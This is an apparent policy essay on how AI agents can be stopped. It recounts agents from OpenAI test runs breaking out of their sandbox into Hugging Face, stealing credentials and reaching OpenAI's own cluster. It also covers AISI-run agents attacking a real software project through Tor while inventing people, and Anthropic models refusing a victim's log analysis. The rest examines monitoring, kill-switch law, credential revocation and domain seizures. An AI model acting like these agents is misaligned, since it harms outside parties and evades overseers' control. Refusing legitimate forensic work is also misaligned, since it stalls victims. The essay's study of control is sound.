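Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The first was early on July 9 and the last on the afternoon of July 13, according to the company's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents spent the first two days on other companies' computers. In Calcalist's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf dates the intrusion into the company's own systems to July 11–13.

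Hugging Face ended the intrusion two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. Its staff closed the openings the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, and revoked and replaced the stolen credentials. They also reported it to law enforcement. On July 16 the company announced that an autonomous agent system had broken in. It still didn't know whether the agents ran on a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or on an open-weight one, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

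The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On July 19, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents misbehaving inside the company's research systems, and the staff began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours later. Nobody had yet connected the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion.

On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and it contacted Hugging Face again. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, and its investigators had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its models' role in the intrusion on July 21.

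Shutting the models down took longer. The main model's whole family was reported shut down by July 23, and on July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On July 29 it shut down one more version from the family, which it had found only after the first round of shutdowns.

### Who could have stopped the agents

OpenAI was both developer and operator, so it could have stopped the agents completely at any time. It also had early warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On June 27, an alert led staff to a run of the same cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. After a related outage in early July, OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity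 tests on July 7. The leaders handling that outage didn't know how significant the May observations were.

Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems, but it had no control over the model. The agents worked from an outside sandbox (an isolated space for running code) hosted by Modal, a cloud company. Modal's chief technology officer told Seetharaman, Satter and Cai (2026) of Reuters that the sandbox belonged to a customer who had left it open for anyone on the internet to run code in. Modal says that the agents stayed inside that customer's application and affected no other customers. The agents were running code in the sandbox by July 9. If Modal or the customer had closed it that day, the agents would have lost their base two days before they entered Hugging Face. Modal confirmed its customer's involvement on July 28, after Hugging Face had published its timeline.

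The agents also used other people's accounts. OpenAI (2026) counted four connected to the intrusion, each on a different service. The agents relayed traffic through one, stored data in another, and only read from the other two. Each service could have suspended the account, but the account holder was also a victim, and cancelling the exposed credential would have done less harm. OpenAI was still notifying the owners of affected services in late July.

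Hugging Face's containment ended the intrusion but did not stop the agents. In the days up to July 19, they worked their way into OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster there. That ended only after OpenAI started stopping the test runs. Hugging Face could shut out the agents without knowing whose they were, but stopping them altogether required knowing where they were running.

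### Two halves of the evidence

Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside sandbox while fighting the intrusion. The logs contained thousands of commands and showed in detail what the agents had done, but the company still couldn't name the operator.

Developers' safeguards also hindered the investigation. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. A developer that restricts dangerous requests should have a quick way to exempt verified victims,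 or it will slow their efforts to find out whose agent attacked them.

OpenAI knew who was running the agents but not whom they had attacked. The two companies identified the agents by comparing a few credentials and one account name, but only after an alert about something else had prompted OpenAI's staff to investigate. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's post of July 16. OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" in Reuters' reporting without specifying any, and its own technical report later gave a similar order of events.

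This was a fairly easy case, because the operator kept records and came forward. A criminal running a downloaded model would have done neither. Hugging Face could still have ended that intrusion the same way, but it might never have learned who was behind it. Schneier on Security imagines the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model and predicts an international crisis. A week without knowing who was responsible would then be much more dangerous, because officials might blame the wrong country or mistake an accident for an attack.

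Identifying the operator doesn't settle who is legally responsible, either. Schneier on Security asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law Amazon used against Perplexity. It compares the case to the Morris worm, a program that spread out of control after a graduate student released it as an experiment in 1988. But the law generally requires intent, and OpenAI says that no human directed the agents' dangerous actions. In the Perplexity case, the appeals court could point to a customer who had sent the assistant to Amazon, whereas nobody sent these agents to Hugging Face.

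### What each view would have changed

Before July 20, a government with shutdown powers would not have known whom to order to stop the runs, and by then OpenAI was already stopping them. The government could have been more useful as an investigator. Hugging Face had told law enforcement by July 16. An agency could have sent Hugging Face's evidence to every large developer and required each to search its records within a day, which might have saved several days. The AI Kill Switch Act requires incident reports only from AI companies and sets up no channel for victims to report incidents.

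The intrusion is hardest to reconcile with the view that developers and operators should decide. Supporters of that view argue that these companies usually find out first, but OpenAI, which was both developer and operator here, found out last. OpenAI has been willing to pause a model in at least one other case. A day before its announcement, it had described pausing a different unreleased model that had left its sandbox, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. But it wasn't watching these runs closely enough. OpenAI monitors the written reasoning of many of its models for signs of misbehaviour, but had not done so in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI refined its monitoring using what it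 learned from the incident.

OpenAI also now requires its staff to pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, staff saw warning signs but let the test continue because they were unsure. The new rule is therefore an improvement, and it probably matters more than better monitors.

Credential issuers could together have revoked the stolen credentials in more places, but they would not have learned who operated the agents, because the credentials belonged to other people. A certificate naming the operator helps only when an agent presents it, and these agents got in with someone else's login. Shared notices would have been more useful. If Hugging Face had circulated the name of the storage account on July 13, the storage service could have frozen the account and OpenAI could have searched its logs for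 the name. This would not have leaked any secrets, because an account name alone doesn't give access to the account.

Separate decisions come closest to what worked. Hugging Face defended itself without an issuer or a court order, and without knowing who was responsible. But it has a security team and the computers to run a large model during an emergency. Even so, the agents had root access, meaning full control, on at least one of its production machines before it shut them out. A small company might have taken weeks to notice. Hugging Face's success also did not protect anyone else, since the agents later made progress inside OpenAI.

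### Would the AI Kill Switch Act have applied?

The Act's sponsors cited the intrusion, but the posted draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed it (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026). The drafters therefore did not have this case in mind when they excluded testing.

The U.S. House of Representatives text covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming requires a controlled environment, which Hugging Face's live systems were not, so to claim this exemption OpenAI would have to rely on "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. The wording helps OpenAI, because if control is part of what distinguishes red-teaming from other structured testing, the latter presumably doesn't have to be controlled.

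The government's best answer relies on the word "outside". The test began at OpenAI, but the intrusion happened at a company that had never agreed to take part. This reading is more sensible, because otherwise a developer could avoid the Act after almost any accident by pointing out that the model was being tested. But other readings are possible, and an official deciding whether to issue an emergency order shouldn't have to depend on winning that argument later in court.

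Even without the exclusion, the Secretary would have had to show that a covered incident had occurred. Neither company has described deaths or damage on the scale the bill requires, so the most likely category is loss of control. That category requires an unintended goal, but OpenAI intended its agents to solve the test. The agents were looking for the solutions at Hugging Face, so they arguably pursued the intended goal by forbidden means. The Secretary could respond that the bill's examples include altering safety restrictions without permission, which concerns means rather than goals.

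It is also unclear whether the Act covers the model that did most of the damage, an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI would probably qualify as a covered company through its commercial models, but the text doesn't clearly extend a company's duties to models it uses only internally. Congress should state that the Act covers these models, since developers often test their most capable systems long before selling them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the intrusion, was on sale, so an order to stop it everywhere would have cut off paying customers who had nothing to do with the test.

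If the Act had applied, its most valuable provision might have been the requirement that the government verify a shutdown. OpenAI reported that the whole model family was shut down by July 23, then found another version six days later. An outside inspector might have found it sooner.

### When a government body ran the agent

Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had to stop agents that it was running itself. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). It had set seven models a cybersecurity challenge, in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case,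 an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to argue for it. The project's human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Within an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. They knew the agent was their own, but an outsider would have found it very hard to identify the owner. The agent had sent traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, so the project's maintainer could reject the code but had little chance of tracing it to a government office. The Tor traffic also triggered AISI's alarm. AISI then told GitHub, which hosted the project, and they worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and warn the users it had contacted.

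AISI responded much better than OpenAI had in June, since it stopped everything before investigating, but it was not much better at noticing the problem. The agents' misconduct had begun on July 25, and general security monitoring raised the alarm because AISI had no system for watching the tests as they ran. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents from its own cybersecurity tests, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Public and private testers evidently had similar blind spots, so putting a government in charge of an agent doesn't by itself make anyone notice misconduct sooner.

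The AI Kill Switch Act would fit this incident even less well. The agents hadn't escaped, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access, and the runs were clearly structured testing. AISI sells no AI, so it wouldn't be a covered company, and an American order would have had to go to Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic could presumably have withdrawn AISI's access to Mythos 5, but it had little reason to suspect anything, because AISI had permission to test the model's hacking skills with some of the safeguards switched off, and an attack on a real project may look much like an attack on a simulated one.

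## How fast revocation takes effect: evidence from web certificates

AISI could stop its agents within an hour of noticing them because it controlled the machines they ran on. Most revoking authorities lack that control and have to notify other people's computers that a permission has ended. Web certificates provide good evidence of how long this takes, because issuers have been revoking them for decades and researchers have measured the results.

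### Lists and live checks

Suppose a thief steals the private key of a Lisbon hotel's website. The thief can now run a convincing copy of the site on any network where they can redirect guests' traffic, such as a café's Wi-Fi. The hotel asks the issuer to revoke the site's certificate. The rules of the CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate issuers and browser makers, give the issuer 24 hours to do so once it has evidence of the theft. But the revoked certificate still has a valid signature and an expiry date that may be months away, so revocation protects guests only if their browsers receive that information.

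The older way to tell browsers about a revocation is a certificate revocation list, a signed file with the serial numbers of the certificates that an issuer has revoked. Before opening the hotel's site, the browser downloads the file and looks for the serial number of the hotel's certificate. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) found that the list for a typical certificate was 51 kilobytes, but some lists were as large as 76 megabytes.

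A newer method, the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), lets the browser check a single certificate with the issuer. The reply is small, but the browser has to wait for it, and the issuer learns which site the user is visiting. The site's server can avoid most of the delay and the loss of privacy by fetching the reply itself and sending it with the certificate. In 2015, only 3% of certificates came from servers that supported this.

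Browser makers also had to decide what to do when a certificate status check got no reply. Most browsers accepted the certificate. Refusing to open the site would have been safest, but a fault at one issuer could then have made thousands of legitimate sites unreachable, and users would have blamed the browser. Accepting the certificate helps attackers, because anyone who can redirect a user's traffic can usually block the status check too.

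### What browsers did in 2015

Liu and colleagues used 74 scans of the internet, made between October 2013 and March 2015, to collect about 5 million certificates that had been valid at some point. Issuers had revoked more than 8% of them. This share was probably unusually high, because the Heartbleed flaw of April 2014 exposed private keys and forced many sites to replace their certificates. Almost 1% of the certificates still in use had been revoked, but the site operators hadn't noticed or hadn't bothered to replace them.

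The researchers then tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system. No mobile browser checked for revocation. On desktop computers, every browser except Internet Explorer accepted a site's certificate when it couldn't find out whether the certificate had been revoked. Chrome relied mainly on a list Google compiled, which contained 0.35% of all revocations.

Site administrators saw little point in revoking certificates that browsers wouldn't check, and browser makers saw little point in checking when administrators rarely revoked. The measurements are dated, but the same deadlock could easily develop with AI agents. An airline that has never received a revocation notice about an agent has little reason to pay for software that acts on such notices.

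### Giving the browser every revocation

Certificate issuers are now dropping live checks. The CA/Browser Forum (2023) made them optional and required issuers to publish a new revocation list within 24 hours of recording a revocation. Let's Encrypt turned off its live checks on August 6, 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, since a government could force an issuer to record visits even if it had not done so before. Cost was also a reason, as the service handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak that year. Google's certificate business postponed dropping live checks until May 1, 2026 because some customers needed more time (Google Trust Services, *October 2025*, 2025).

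Live checks of agents' tokens could create an even heavier load, because an agent may make hundreds of requests where a person makes one visit.

Mozilla's *CRLite* describes a better way for Firefox to use revocation lists, by compressing the revocations of all publicly logged certificates into a file small enough to keep on the user's computer. Firefox updates the file every 12 hours and checks it whenever it opens a secure connection, without telling anyone which site the user is visiting. The updates average 300 kilobytes a day, about a thousandth of the data needed to download every issuer's lists daily. Replacing live checks also made Firefox faster, because they had delayed connections by a median of 100 milliseconds. Mozilla turned CRLite on for all desktop users in 2025 and has since worked on bringing it to Android. When Mozilla made the comparison, Chrome's hand-picked list covered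 only about 1% of revocations.

Mozilla includes every revocation because it can't tell which ones matter for security. About half have no stated reason, and issuers often use the available reason codes ambiguously. A federation of agent issuers that honoured only some revocations would therefore need clearer categories than web certificates have.

Even with CRLite, revocation is slow compared with how fast an agent can act. An issuer may take 24 hours to revoke the hotel's certificate and another 24 to publish the new list, and Firefox may take 12 more to fetch its next update. Revocation can therefore take 60 hours even when everyone meets their deadlines, and in that time an agent performing two actions a second could perform 432,000. Issuers don't always meet their deadlines. Mozilla's *DigiCert* incident thread records that several of the issuer's large customers struggled to replace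 their certificates within 24 hours, and a court order also delayed some revocations.

### Letting certificates expire

Browsers may skip a revocation check, but they reliably enforce expiry dates. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) bases much of its case for shorter certificate lifetimes on this difference. Revocation works only if the issuer acts, the browser checks the certificate's status and the status service responds, whereas expiry depends only on the browser and its clock. Shorter lifetimes also limit the harm from certificates whose information is no longer accurate, for example because the holder has sold the domain name.

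The ballot to shorten certificate lifetimes passed in April 2025, with 25 issuers in favour, none against and five abstaining. All four browser makers that voted (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) supported it. The maximum life of a certificate fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026. It will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029, according to SC Magazine UK's *Browser Certificates See Overhaul, 47 Day Lifespans by 2029*.

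Since January 2026, Let's Encrypt has offered anyone a certificate that lasts 160 hours, a little over six days. In *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, McPherrin (2026) calls revocation "an unreliable system" and recommends the short certificates to sites that have fully automated their renewals. They remain optional, and *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, also from Let's Encrypt, reports that the vast majority of Let's Encrypt certificates still lasted 90 days in July 2026.

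The Forum's rules don't require issuers to revoke certificates this short-lived. A thief with the hotel's key could therefore use it for up to 160 hours, longer than the 60 hours that revocation might take to reach Firefox. But the 160-hour limit holds in every browser, including those that never check a revocation list. Agents also need a fixed time limit, but a much shorter one, because an agent taking two actions a second could take more than a million in 160 hours.

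Short certificate lifetimes also let an issuer cut off a site by declining the next renewal, without announcing anything. The drawback is that a long enough outage at the issuer has the same effect. A hotel with a six-day certificate has a few days to find another issuer, but an agent with a five-minute token might stop halfway through a booking.

### How browser makers cut off an issuer

Browser makers act much faster against an issuer than issuers do against individual sites. Each browser or operating system comes with a list of issuers it trusts. If its maker removes an issuer from the list, all of that issuer's certificates stop working in that software.

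In 2011, an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, to create false certificates, including one for Google's sites that an attacker used to intercept a Chrome user's connection. On August 30, Mozilla (2011) announced new versions of Firefox that no longer trusted DigiNotar. According to US-CERT's *Fraudulent DigiNotar SSL Certificate* (2011), Microsoft removed the company from Windows' trust list, and Chrome had built-in protection against the attack. Within days, a handful of companies had cut off an issuer for most of the world's web users without an order from a court or regulator.

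After Mozilla's first attempt to block DigiNotar, Firefox might still accept certificates from DigiNotar if another trusted issuer had signed DigiNotar's own certificate. On September 6, Mozilla (2011) released another update that explicitly rejected DigiNotar's own certificates, regardless of who else had signed them. Similarly, an agent with permissions from two parties may still be able to act if only one of them withdraws its approval.

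Browser makers could have acted much earlier if they had known about the false certificates. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) criticizes DigiNotar for not telling Mozilla when it found and revoked some of them six weeks before, even though some were for Mozilla's own add-ons site. DigiNotar also didn't know how many false certificates existed, so it couldn't list them all. Mozilla made its removal of DigiNotar permanent partly for these reasons. Honest customers, including Dutch government sites, also lost their certificates.

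The browser makers treated Entrust, a large North American issuer, more gently. In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates that autumn, after the company had spent years breaking industry rules and failing to make promised improvements. Mozilla set a similar cut-off for the end of November. Certificates Entrust had issued before the cut-offs continued to work until they expired, so its customers had months to move to another issuer.

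The difference in speed was reasonable because someone was using DigiNotar's false certificates to spy on people, whereas Entrust was careless but had no intruder issuing certificates in its name. A body that admits and expels the issuers of agents' credentials should be able to remove an issuer either quickly or gradually.

Browser makers can move this quickly because they control software that already checks their list every time someone opens a secure site. No comparable software yet checks a list of agents or their issuers. In 2011, browser makers still had to wait for people to install the update, which could take weeks.

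### How long an agent can keep acting

The time that a harmful agent has can be written as:

exposure = detection time + decision time + min(propagation time, remaining credential life)

Detection time runs from the agent's first harmful action until someone notices it. Decision time runs from then until the revoking authority ends the permission. Propagation time runs from that point until the last site that would accept the credential receives the revocation and enforces it. The formula uses the shorter of propagation time and remaining credential life because the agent loses access when that last site enforces the revocation or when the credential expires, whichever comes first.

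Suppose the travel agent starts buying tickets with stolen cards. The payment company notices after ten minutes and takes five more to decide to revoke its access. The agent received a new 15-minute token just before that decision, and the airlines don't check for revocations, so the token works until it expires. The agent's exposure is 10 + 5 + 15 = 30 minutes, long enough for 3,600 actions at two a second.

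If a notice reached every airline within a minute, the total would fall to 16 minutes and 1,920 actions. An even faster notice would prevent at most 120 more actions, because the agent performed the other 1,800 before anyone decided to stop it. Halving the detection time would prevent another 600.

Detection mattered even more at AISI, whose agents misbehaved for about three days before anyone noticed. A credential that expired in seconds would have made almost no difference if AISI's systems had kept renewing it.

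A token's expiry stops an agent only if the issuer refuses to give the agent a new one. If the payment company ends the agent's permission but the airline's issuer hasn't received notice, the agent can exchange its 15-minute token for another and continue.

### Credentials that run out by themselves

South recommends limiting how many times an agent can use a credential, which caps the harm no matter how fast the agent works. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares this limit with other ways of ending access.

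In Parakhin's simulation, an agent made 100 calls per unit of time. After revocation, it could make 6,000 more calls with a credential that lasted 60 units, 2,400 if the system checked credentials when the agent used them, and 500 if the issuer sent a notice that took five units to arrive. With a credential limited to 50 uses, it made 50. These totals follow almost directly from the settings, so they illustrate the arithmetic more than they test it. The use limit applies to each credential separately, so an agent with ten credentials could make ten times as many calls.

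*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) is about agents that create helper agents. If an operator stops the main agent, its helpers may keep working for up to an hour on tokens they already hold. In Deochake's design, the main agent sends its helpers a signed message, called a heartbeat, every ten seconds, and a helper must include a recent one whenever it proves its identity to a site. The site checks the signature with a saved public key and the heartbeat's age with its own clock, so it doesn't need to contact the issuer. When the main agent stops, the heartbeats stop too, and no one has to find the helpers or notify the sites.

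If sites accept heartbeats up to 30 seconds old, a helper loses access within 40 seconds: 30 for the permitted age and up to ten for the interval between heartbeats. Any error in the site's clock can add to this. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds, compared with a maximum of 3,600 for a one-hour token, which is the basis for the paper's claim of a 90-fold improvement. Compared with the 15-minute token in the travel example, the improvement would be about 22-fold.

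Deochake also tested the design on five helpers running on GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. After the main agent stopped, helpers with ordinary tokens made 175 more tool calls in the roughly 45 seconds before the test ended. They could have continued for the rest of the hour. Helpers that needed heartbeats made 48 calls in about 12 seconds and then none. Both groups made roughly four calls a second, so the heartbeats didn't slow the helpers down. In another test, a helper received a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors. It kept trying, but the system blocked all ten attempts.

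The table applies these methods to the travel agent, with ten minutes for detection and five for the decision in every row.

| What ends the agent's access | Time after the decision | Total exposure | Actions at two a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour token expires | 60 minutes | 75 minutes | 9,000 |
| 15-minute token expires | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 3,600 |
| Notice reaches every site | 1 minute | 16 minutes | 1,920 |
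| Heartbeats stop | 40 seconds | 15 minutes 40 seconds | 1,880 |
| Credential runs out after 50 more uses | 25 seconds | 15 minutes 25 seconds | 1,850 |

If a network fault stops heartbeats for 40 seconds, honest agents lose access too. Deochake suggests sending heartbeats by two routes or preparing some in advance, though those prepared in advance could also let a revoked agent keep its access for longer. In a simulation where one heartbeat in ten went missing, sites wrongly refused 0.15% of attempts, and either remedy cut this to 0.01%.

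Stopping a single helper is harder. Deochake proposes that the main agent stop sending heartbeats to that helper alone. But all the helpers receive the same heartbeat, so the excluded one could get a copy from another and keep working. Addressing each heartbeat to a specific helper would fix this but would require more messages.

The design also gives control to whoever runs the main agent, usually the operator. A criminal operator would keep sending heartbeats, and so would someone who stole the key that signs them. The issuer could stop such an operator by sending the heartbeats itself, but then every agent would depend on the issuer being online.

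### Notices that arrive but don't take effect

A revocation can reach an organisation without reaching the computers that have to enforce it. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* divides the process into six stages. The issuer records the revocation, queues a notice and gets an acknowledgement. The receiving system stores the notice, the gateways that relay agents' requests start refusing the agent, and someone confirms that the agent's actions have stopped.

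The researchers built a system with two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. A login server sent both receivers a signed revocation notice in the CAEP format, an OpenID Foundation standard. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored the notice, so the revocation appeared to the sender to have worked. Of the 225 calls in total, 112 went to the gateways that had been cut off. Those gateways accepted all 112, and each call changed a file or a database.

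The result was the same in all 30 rounds and on a second set of machines. Once the researchers restored the connection, the gateways refused every call. The figure of 112 comes from how the researchers divided the calls between the receivers, so it doesn't indicate how often notices fail in practice.

Another test used a live agent that could change its plans when refused. When the revocation notice reached the gateways, the agent made 31 more calls across 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. When the notice got stuck, the agent made 344 calls and 145 changes. The agent evidently gave up soon after being refused, although a more capable model might have looked for another way in.

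An issuer will therefore sometimes be wrong if it treats a revocation as complete once a receiver has stored the notice. Even confirmation from every gateway isn't enough, because the agent may have acted before the last one confirmed. Giving receivers a second way to collect notices doesn't help if the sender has already removed the acknowledged notice from its queue. Members of a federation should have to report when they have started refusing an agent, not just when they have received the notice. The web certificate system never required such reports, which is one reason it took outside researchers to discover how little browsers were checking.

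### Work already under way

Some of an agent's actions continue after every site has stopped accepting its credential. Suppose the travel agent asks a hotel's booking system at 11 p.m. to confirm 20 rooms at midnight, and the operator revokes the agent at 11:30. The booking system checked the credential when it accepted the job and may not check again, in which case it will still confirm the rooms at midnight.

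*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how to prove that a withdrawn grant of authority can have no further effects. The paper calls this root-scoped quiescence, where the "root" is the original grant. First, the issuer stops creating new permissions under that grant. Each service that could still act then installs a block that checks the grant again immediately before acting. Finally, the services account for whatever they accepted before the block and for any messages still travelling between them. If a service can't supply this evidence, the result is "indeterminate", and nobody may treat the agent's work as finished.

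Work that someone else has independently authorised can continue, but the service must first switch it to that grant. If another customer had also approved a room, for example, the hotel could keep it under that customer's permission instead of the travel company's withdrawn one.

Zhu and Wang tested the steps separately on an already scheduled action. When they only cancelled the task, the service acknowledged the cancellation but still carried out the action in both tests. Stopping new permissions at the issuer didn't prevent the action either. When they also added a block at the service, the action failed in both tests. The block stayed in place after a restart and also stopped a second process working from old information.

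These were among 17 test cases run on a local system with no outside companies involved. They support the logic of the design but don't show that hotels and payment companies will adopt it. A hotel may have good commercial reasons not to recheck every booking at the last moment. For large orders, though, a second check just before payment would cost little compared with the possible loss. The exposure formula leaves out scheduled work, so an operator that revokes an agent should also ask each service what work is still queued.

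### Which model is fastest at each stage

The OpenAI and AISI incidents showed that no model reliably detects a problem first. A government will rarely be first unless a victim or a company reports to it, so fast reporting is more useful than a faster shutdown order.

The next stage, the decision itself, is fastest when each party decides separately, because an airline needs nobody's agreement to block an agent from its own site. Developers and operators can decide nearly as quickly about their own accounts and agents. When issuers automatically follow one another's revocations, the second issuer doesn't have to investigate, but somebody still has to make the first decision. A government order under the AI Kill Switch Act would normally take longest, since it requires a formal finding and consultation.

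The fastest way to stop an agent everywhere depends on how it runs. If its model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can refuse the agent's next request without notifying any airline or hotel. This works until the operator switches to another model. If the agent uses an open-weight model, an honest operator can stop the program and its heartbeats. If the operator is dishonest, the quickest way to withdraw the agent's credentials from many sites is through a federation, provided that the credentials last only minutes and the federation's members confirm that they are refusing them.

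A central authority could match that speed only if sites already checked its list before admitting any agent, as browsers check their lists of trusted issuers. A government that only orders a developer to act can't be faster than a developer that acts on its own. To be faster, the government would have to persuade sites to adopt the list well before an emergency, because a site that has never used one can't start within a few hours.

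## Misuse and overreach: evidence from domain seizures

Almost every program consults the same directory of domain names before it opens a website. An authority that changes an entry in that directory can make a site unreachable around the world, often within hours, without asking any other site to cooperate. Governments and companies have used this power against criminals, and several times they have harmed people who had done nothing wrong.

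### Taking a domain offline

Suppose the travel company's website has a name ending in .com. The company rents the name from a registrar, a business that sells domain names to the public. The registrar enters the name in the master list of .com names, which is kept by a single company called the registry. The entry points to a name server, a computer that stores the site's IP address. When a customer types the name, a lookup server finds the name server through the registry and gets the address from it.

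A registrar can suspend a domain name, point it to a different name server or transfer it to someone else, but only if it sold the name. The registry can do the same to any name with its ending. Linux Magazine's *Microsoft Grabs No-IP.com Domains* explains that a seizure means changing the name server to one that the new owner controls. Because .com has only one official list, the change eventually reaches every lookup server in the world, but many keep old answers for hours or days to save time, which delays both the seizure and any correction.

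*Guidance for Preparing Domain Name Orders, Seizures & Takedowns* (2012) advises people drafting court orders to consider a domain's registration and public ownership record as well as its name server. Seizing a domain name leaves the site itself running, and its owner can register another name.

ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the domain name system, accredits registrars and registries for general endings such as .com. It doesn't set the rules for country endings such as Portugal's .pt, according to WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. ICANN can end a company's accreditation, but it doesn't switch off individual sites. In 2022 it refused Ukraine's request to disable Russia's endings.

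A court can order any registrar or registry in its jurisdiction to act on a domain name. The .com registry is an American company, so American courts have this power over every .com name. Under the dispute policy in ICANN's *Redline Proposed Curative Rights Updates to UDRP* (2026), registrars must cancel or transfer a name when the holder requests it or a dispute panel rules against the holder. They may also act under their own customer contracts.

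A seizure could also disable AI agents that identify themselves through Web Bot Auth, because sites could no longer fetch the travel company's public key from its domain. The domain's new holder could publish a different key and sign requests as the travel company.

### The wrong target: Dajaz1

In November 2010, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) seized the domain of Dajaz1, a hip-hop blog that it suspected of copyright infringement. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, many of the suspect links had come from artists and record labels, including Kanye West and a vice president of a major label.

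The government then had to justify keeping the domain. It asked the judge for three extensions while it waited for evidence from the Recording Industry Association of America and other rights-holders, but never received enough to make a case, Courthouse News reports. The extensions were secret, so Dajaz1's lawyers couldn't challenge them. Techdirt's *Judge Lets Feds Censor Blog For Over A Year* (2012) found that the government kept the domain even after extensions had expired. One ran out on September 13, 2011, and the judge didn't sign the next until September 19. The last expired on November 11, almost a month before Dajaz1 got its domain back.

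ICE returned the domain in December 2011 without filing charges. In Ars Technica's *ICE admits year-long seizure of music blog was a mistake*, an ICE spokesman called dropping the case "the appropriate and just result" but wouldn't say why the government had changed its mind. The court records stayed sealed until May 2012. Techdirt's *After Illegally Censoring Websites For Five Years On Bogus Copyright Charges* (2015) describes two more domains that the government returned after five years.

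Court supervision alone didn't protect Dajaz1, because a judge had approved the delays. The government relied on evidence from the industry that had complained, which had little reason to hurry once the site was down. An airline or payment company that reports an agent could be just as slow to produce its evidence.

### Too much at once: mooo.com and No-IP

In February 2011, ICE was pursuing websites that distributed child sexual abuse images. It obtained a warrant from a judge and asked the registries to redirect the domains to a warning page, TorrentFreak reports. One was mooo.com, which belonged to FreeDNS, a service that let the public create their own addresses under that name, such as anna.mooo.com. About 84,000 of these addresses went down with it. Visitors to personal blogs and small businesses saw a government banner about child pornography and prison sentences of up to 30 years.

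The authorities reversed the seizure after a day and a half, but the effects lasted about three more days, according to HuffPost's *U.S. Anti-Child Pornography Operation Accidentally Shuts Down 84,000 Sites*. Reason's *Better That 84,000 Be Libeled Than 10 Go Free* points out that the government celebrated the seizure of ten domains in its press release and didn't mention the mistake. A public correction would have been at least as valuable as a quick repair to people whose sites had carried the banner.

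Even if one address under mooo.com had been illegal, the registry couldn't have blocked only that address, because it lists mooo.com but not the addresses under it. FreeDNS kept the records for those addresses and could have removed a single one.

Microsoft tried to be more selective in 2014, and the result was worse. It was pursuing two malware families, Bladabindi and Jenxcus, whose operators used addresses from No-IP. No-IP gives a fixed name to a home computer or camera whose IP address keeps changing. On June 30, after a Nevada judge granted a temporary restraining order, Microsoft took control of 23 of No-IP's domains. It planned to answer lookups for honest customers and block those for malware, according to The Register (2014).

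The filter failed almost immediately. No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014) reports that nearly 5 million addresses stopped working and that 1.8 million customers' websites and devices became unreachable. The Register puts the figure at up to 4 million systems. Microsoft began returning the domains after two days, but the last users took nearly a week to get back online, according to Lemos's *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* (2014).

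The seizure disrupted the malware, but Microsoft hadn't warned No-IP, which could have removed the malicious addresses without touching the others. In its filing, according to a passage a reader quoted on the SANS Internet Storm Center site, Microsoft told the judge that No-IP's owner would "suffer no harm" because the free service earned no known income. This argument left out No-IP's paying customers and everyone who relied on the free service. On July 9 the companies announced a settlement, whose terms are confidential. Microsoft accepted that No-IP's owner "was not knowingly involved" with the malware.

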